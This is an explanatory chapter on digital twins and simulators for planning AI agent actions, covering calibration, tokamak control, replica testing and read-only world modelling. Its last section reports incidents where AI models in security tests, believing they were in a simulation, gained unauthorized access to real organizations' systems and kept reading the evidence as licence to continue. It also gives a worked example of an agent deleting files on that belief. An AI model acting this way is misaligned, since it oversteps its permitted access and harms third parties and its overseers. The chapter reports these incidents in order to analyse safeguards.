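A simulator that reads the live system resembles a *digital twin*. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation of a particular natural, engineered or social system. New data from the system keep the twin up to date, and the twin's predictions inform decisions about the system. The term dates from around 2010, when NASA planners used it for simulations that would follow individual aircraft and spacecraft throughout their service lives.

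### What makes a simulator a twin

*Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) uses a stricter definition with three levels. People update a *digital model* by hand, and it controls nothing. A *digital shadow* receives data automatically but doesn't control the system. A *digital twin* automatically receives data and controls the system. This definition excludes monitoring software, which controls nothing, and ordinary controllers, which contain no model that mirrors the system. The National Academies' definition also includes systems in which a person makes the final decision.

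Both definitions require a model that follows one particular system. This separates a twin from other simulators, as the shared server illustrates:

| | For the shared server | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General simulator | A program that models file servers in general | This server may be unusual |
| Copied test environment | The server's real software, running on a copy of its files | The copy goes out of date, and no colleagues work in it |
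| Learned world model | A neural network trained on the server's log | The log may lack the action or be out of date |
| Digital twin | Any of these, regularly corrected with data from this server | The data may be wrong or leave out what matters |

### Keeping a twin current

Calibrating a twin means estimating its *states*, which change as the system runs, and its *parameters*, which describe more lasting properties. For example, the free space on a disk is a state, and the disk's speed is a parameter.

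Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, describe the process for a laboratory crane about 50 by 70 centimetres in size, which moves miniature shipping containers:

1. Before each move, the controller uses the model to plan a path that leaves the container swinging as little as possible when it arrives.
2. The crane carries out the move, and the controller records its motion.
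3. A program compares the measurements with the model's predictions, for example by the square root of their average squared difference.
4. If the error is too large, the program searches for parameter values that fit the recorded data better.
5. If no values fit, the crane's structure has probably changed, and the model needs new equations.

The check uses only data from normal operation, because a working crane can't stop for experiments, so it doesn't cover other conditions. Similarly, a twin of the server could predict every compression correctly for a year without anyone having checked its predictions about deletion.

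Digital twins need regular correction because the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, a change engineers call *concept drift*. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists causes such as ageing equipment, failing sensors, variable materials and new ways of operating the system. It recommends running an updated model alongside the live one and letting the new model influence decisions only after it passes validation.

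*Darpan* (2026), a framework for twins of computing systems, updates its estimate μ of how long a job takes after each real job:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + α(xₜ − μₜ₋₁)

Here x is the time the latest job took, and α sets how quickly the estimate changes. Suppose a new disk cuts the time for compressing a folder from ten minutes to six. With α = 0.1, the estimate is still 7.4 minutes after ten more jobs. *Darpan* excludes simulated jobs from these updates. If it included them, the twin's outdated predictions would pull the estimate back towards ten minutes.

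A twin can also go wrong when the real data it receives is inaccurate. If a temperature sensor slowly drifts upwards, a twin of the building will treat the false readings as real and may cool rooms that are already cold. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) tests for this by corrupting the sensor data and measuring how much the twin's decisions differ from those it would make with correct data.

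### Controlling a fusion plasma

Fusion research provides some of the best evidence that simulated practice can produce real competence. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in place. Its controller has to adjust the voltages of the magnetic coils thousands of times a second because the plasma can quickly become unstable.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a physics simulator to control a tokamak's magnetic coils. They then ran it on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, without further training. There it controlled 19 coils at 10,000 steps per second. In the basic test, the network had to change the plasma's current, shape and position over about a second. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes for the current, against a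 goal of staying within 5, and 0.75 centimetres for the shape, against a goal of staying within 2.

The same method produced several more complicated plasma shapes. In one experiment, the network kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

This is background planning, like Dreamer's, with no search on the real machine. Three things helped the network's training carry over:

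- The simulator used known physics, including the balance between magnetic forces and the plasma's pressure. These equations also apply to shapes that the machine has never produced.
- The team added a model of TCV's own sensors and power supplies, with their delays, noise and voltage errors. It also varied properties of the plasma that operators can't control, within ranges taken from past experiments.
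- The network learned to avoid conditions in which the simulator was known to be inaccurate, because training runs stopped with a penalty when they reached them.

The last of these resembles MOReL's HALT state, but Degrave and colleagues already knew some places where their simulator was unreliable, so they didn't have to infer those from an ensemble.

### Correcting the physics with data

Shutting a plasma down is harder to simulate. As the current falls, the plasma approaches several kinds of instability, and a sudden loss of control, called a *disruption*, can damage a large machine. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues combined physical equations with neural networks that learned the less understood dynamics from data. The equations reduced the amount of data they needed. They trained the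 model on 311 past shutdowns, only five of which involved the kind of high-performance plasma they wanted to control.

A reinforcement learning program then practised on about 10,000 simulated shutdowns per second, with varied starting conditions and plasma behaviour. It produced a fixed schedule for the current, shape and heating, which the operators programmed into the tokamak by hand. The schedule was meant to bring the current down to 40 kiloamperes and the stored energy to 0.5 kilojoules without a disruption. With the old schedule, the plasma had disrupted at about 80 kiloamperes and 4 kilojoules.

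In one early attempt with the new schedules, the plasma disrupted because its vertical stability was very sensitive to small errors in its distance from the inner wall. The training simulations had not included such errors. After Wang and colleagues added them and computed a new schedule, later plasmas stayed stable despite similar errors. On the last day of experiments, all four shutdowns reached the goal for the current. Two of them started from 170 kiloamperes, 20% above the usual level, and there were no earlier shutdown data from a comparable plasma at that current.

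The experiment included only nine shutdowns, too few to show much about how reliable the method is. It also depended on a machine that could survive a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues expect the risk of disruptions to become intolerable in future reactors with higher currents and more stored energy, where discovering a missing source of error through a failed attempt could be very expensive.

### Randomised settings

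Both teams used a form of *domain randomisation*, which varies a simulator's settings during training so that the policy does not depend on any one of them being right. If ξ is a set of settings drawn from a distribution p, training looks for the policy π with the highest average return:

maximize E[G(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) distinguishes visual randomisation from dynamics randomisation. The first varies features such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, while the second varies physical properties such as mass and friction. For example, OpenAI varied the size, mass and friction of objects while training a policy for a robotic hand, which then handled objects in the real world.

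The range over which a simulator's settings vary matters as much as the fact that they are random. Suppose an engineer trains the server's agent in simulations where the risk of deletion varies evenly between 0% and 20%. Deleting is worth −1 on average, so the agent learns to compress. If the risk varies only between 0% and 2%, deleting is worth 8.9 on average, and the agent learns to delete. Degrave and colleagues could take their ranges from experiments, but an engineer who has never seen a deletion go wrong has little basis for choosing one.

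World Labs combines calibration with randomisation by reconstructing a real robot task as a simulation, then varying the objects, clutter, physics and camera position. The company's *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports that policies trained entirely in these simulations worked on several kinds of physical robot, some of them for hours. This is a company's account of its own product, but the approach is the same one that worked for fusion.

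### Testing repairs in a replica

A team can often copy a software system instead of writing equations for it. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) uses such a copy to plan the recovery of a computer network after an attack. A language model suggests repairs, and the system runs them in an isolated replica before anyone applies them to the real network. It rejects commands that do not run and prioritizes those that lead to the fastest expected recovery, using the time each command takes in the replica.

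This catches the impossible steps that language models often plan. But Gao and colleagues also measured their final results in the replica, so those results don't show how often a repair that works in the replica would fail on a live network. A replica also can't reveal effects outside the copied system. If the server's agent deleted the old files in a replica, the command would succeed and free the expected space, but the test wouldn't show whether a colleague would object.

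### Reading the live system

Some systems are too large to copy, or contain data that nobody may copy. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, propose a simulator that looks things up in the live system while it makes its predictions. Agentic World Modeling (AWM) works as follows:

1. A language model, acting as the agent, proposes an action.
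2. A second instance of the same model, the simulator, receives the action and the history of the plan so far.
3. The simulator makes up to six read-only queries to the live system, such as listing a folder or looking up a customer. It can choose each query after seeing the result of the last.
4. It predicts the system's response. It can use a short Python program for this, for instance to replace a word throughout a document without retyping the text.
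5. The agent treats the prediction as the real response and proposes its next action, until the plan is complete.
6. After N plans, the model scores them all, and the agent carries out the best one on the real system.

Nothing changes in the live system before the last step, so many plans can be simulated at once without interfering with one another. But the simulator has to track simulated changes itself, because if a plan deletes a file in simulation, the live system will still show it.

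One example shows why access to the system matters. The agent had to find out how much money a user had sent through a payment app that month. A simulator without the payment records predicted an empty list, while AWM predicted all 16 payments, totaling $1,029.

### Why one query should depend on the last

Li and colleagues also prove that choosing queries one at a time can require far fewer queries than choosing them all in advance. Suppose a customer's record links to an account, the account links to a policy, and the policy links to the exception that decides the outcome. If each of D steps leads to one of K possible records, a simulator that follows the chain needs at most D + 1 queries.

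A simulator that has to choose all its queries in advance can only guess where the chain ends. With M queries, its chance of including the right record is at most M/Kᴰ, and if it misses that record, it learns nothing useful. To keep its error rate below δ, it needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) · Kᴰ

queries, where β is the amount of information in the last record, in bits. With ten possibilities at each of three steps, β = 100 and an error rate of 10%, that is 890 queries instead of four.

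This is a worst case. If the action already makes clear which records matter, choosing the queries in advance works just as well. To measure the difference in practice, Li and colleagues tested a version of AWM that had to choose its six queries in advance. On AppWorld, a test with nine simulated everyday apps, GPT-5.4 lost 5 points on the easiest tasks and 16 on the hardest. The larger loss on harder tasks fits the theory, but the size of the benefit needs confirmation because GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 lost the same number of tasks in seven of eight groups, which would be very unlikely in two separate experiments.

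### Was it better than just acting?

Li and colleagues compared AWM with SIMIA, a prompted language model that receives a fixed description of the system and predicts the response in one go, and with the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld simulator. They ran the comparison on AppWorld; τ-bench, where the agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop; and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. On average, AWM's success rate was 40 points higher than SIMIA's and 12 points higher than Qwen-AgentWorld's.

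The main comparison leaves out an agent that simply acts without simulating. But Li and colleagues also report a ceiling, the success rate when the agent can make all N attempts in the real environment. With N = 1, this amounts to acting directly. The table combines their results, in percent, with 16 plans for each simulator:

| Model and test | Acting directly | SIMIA | Qwen-AgentWorld | AWM | 16 real attempts |
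|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, τ-bench | 64 | 23 | not tested | 79 | 95 |
| GPT-5.4, AppWorld | 72 | 13 | not tested | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4, OfficeBench | 48 | 16 | not tested | 53 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5, τ-bench | 68 | 26 | 63 | 79 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5, AppWorld | 33 | 14 | 29 | 45 | 81 |
| Qwen3.5, OfficeBench | 52 | 17 | 54 | 62 | 69 |

AWM beat acting directly, without simulation, in five of the six cases, by 5 to 15 points, and did worse in the sixth. These gains are much smaller than its 40-point lead over SIMIA, which always did far worse than acting directly. Qwen-AgentWorld had proved useful for training agents, but it did not clearly improve on acting directly when used to help choose between plans.

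Simulation has a drawback here because the agent writes its whole plan from predicted responses, whereas an agent that acts directly sees the real response after every step. With only one plan, AWM did worse than acting directly in all six cases, by 3 to 20 points. Choosing among 16 plans usually raised its score above that of acting directly. Combining four predictions for each response also helped, raising GPT-5.4 on AppWorld to 78%, compared with 72% for acting directly.

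One of the reference figures is doubtful. Qwen3.5's success rate on AppWorld was 33% with one real attempt and 65% with two, but two independent attempts at that rate should solve at most about 55% of tasks. If the 33% is too low, AWM's advantage in that case is smaller than it looks.

### What read-only access can't supply

Even though AWM had access to the system, many of its predictions were wrong. With Qwen3.5, it predicted 82% of single responses correctly on OfficeBench and 41% on AppWorld. SIMIA predicted 6% and 7% correctly, respectively. Some of AWM's errors may be harmless, such as a list in a different order.

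In all six examples that Li and colleagues print, the action to be predicted was a read, such as opening a spreadsheet. An agent could usually perform that read on the real system without risk, unless an earlier step in its plan would have changed the result. A better comparison would let every method read the real system and simulate only the actions that change something, which would probably shrink AWM's advantage over SIMIA.

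Live systems also change while the agent plans. Nobody else was using the system during the tests. On the shared server, however, a colleague might start work on an old file between the simulator's last query and the deletion. Some reads have side effects. If opening a file updates its date of last use, a simulator that inspects old files makes them look recently used.

For the server's agent, AWM would still be a clear improvement on simulating the deletion in words. With it, the agent could look up a file's owner, then the project the file belongs to, then the email about the audit, even if that email was never in the agent's history. But the agent can only find what someone has recorded, so it would miss a colleague's plan to use the file next month if the colleague had told nobody.

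### When simulated actions are real

All of these methods depend on simulated actions having no real effects. In AWM, a single tool wrongly listed as read-only would break this condition, because the simulator might call it hundreds of times while comparing plans.

The condition has already failed in copied test environments. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four incidents during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

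The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but often misread or ignored it. One spent a long time checking and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It later realized its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the test, it usually carried on. Another recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task.

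Such a belief can change what the agent chooses. Suppose the server's agent gets its +10 for freeing space in either a copy or the real server, but a lost file does harm only on the real server. If the agent is 90% sure that it is in a copy, deleting scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × (−100) = 8, compared with 4.8 for compressing. The agent will delete whenever its confidence is above 58%, even if it estimates the risk to the files correctly.

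Telling an agent that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor safeguard, and so is the agent's own belief that it is in one. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. For a planner on a live server, the equivalent of that isolation is to give the simulator an account without permission to change or delete anything.
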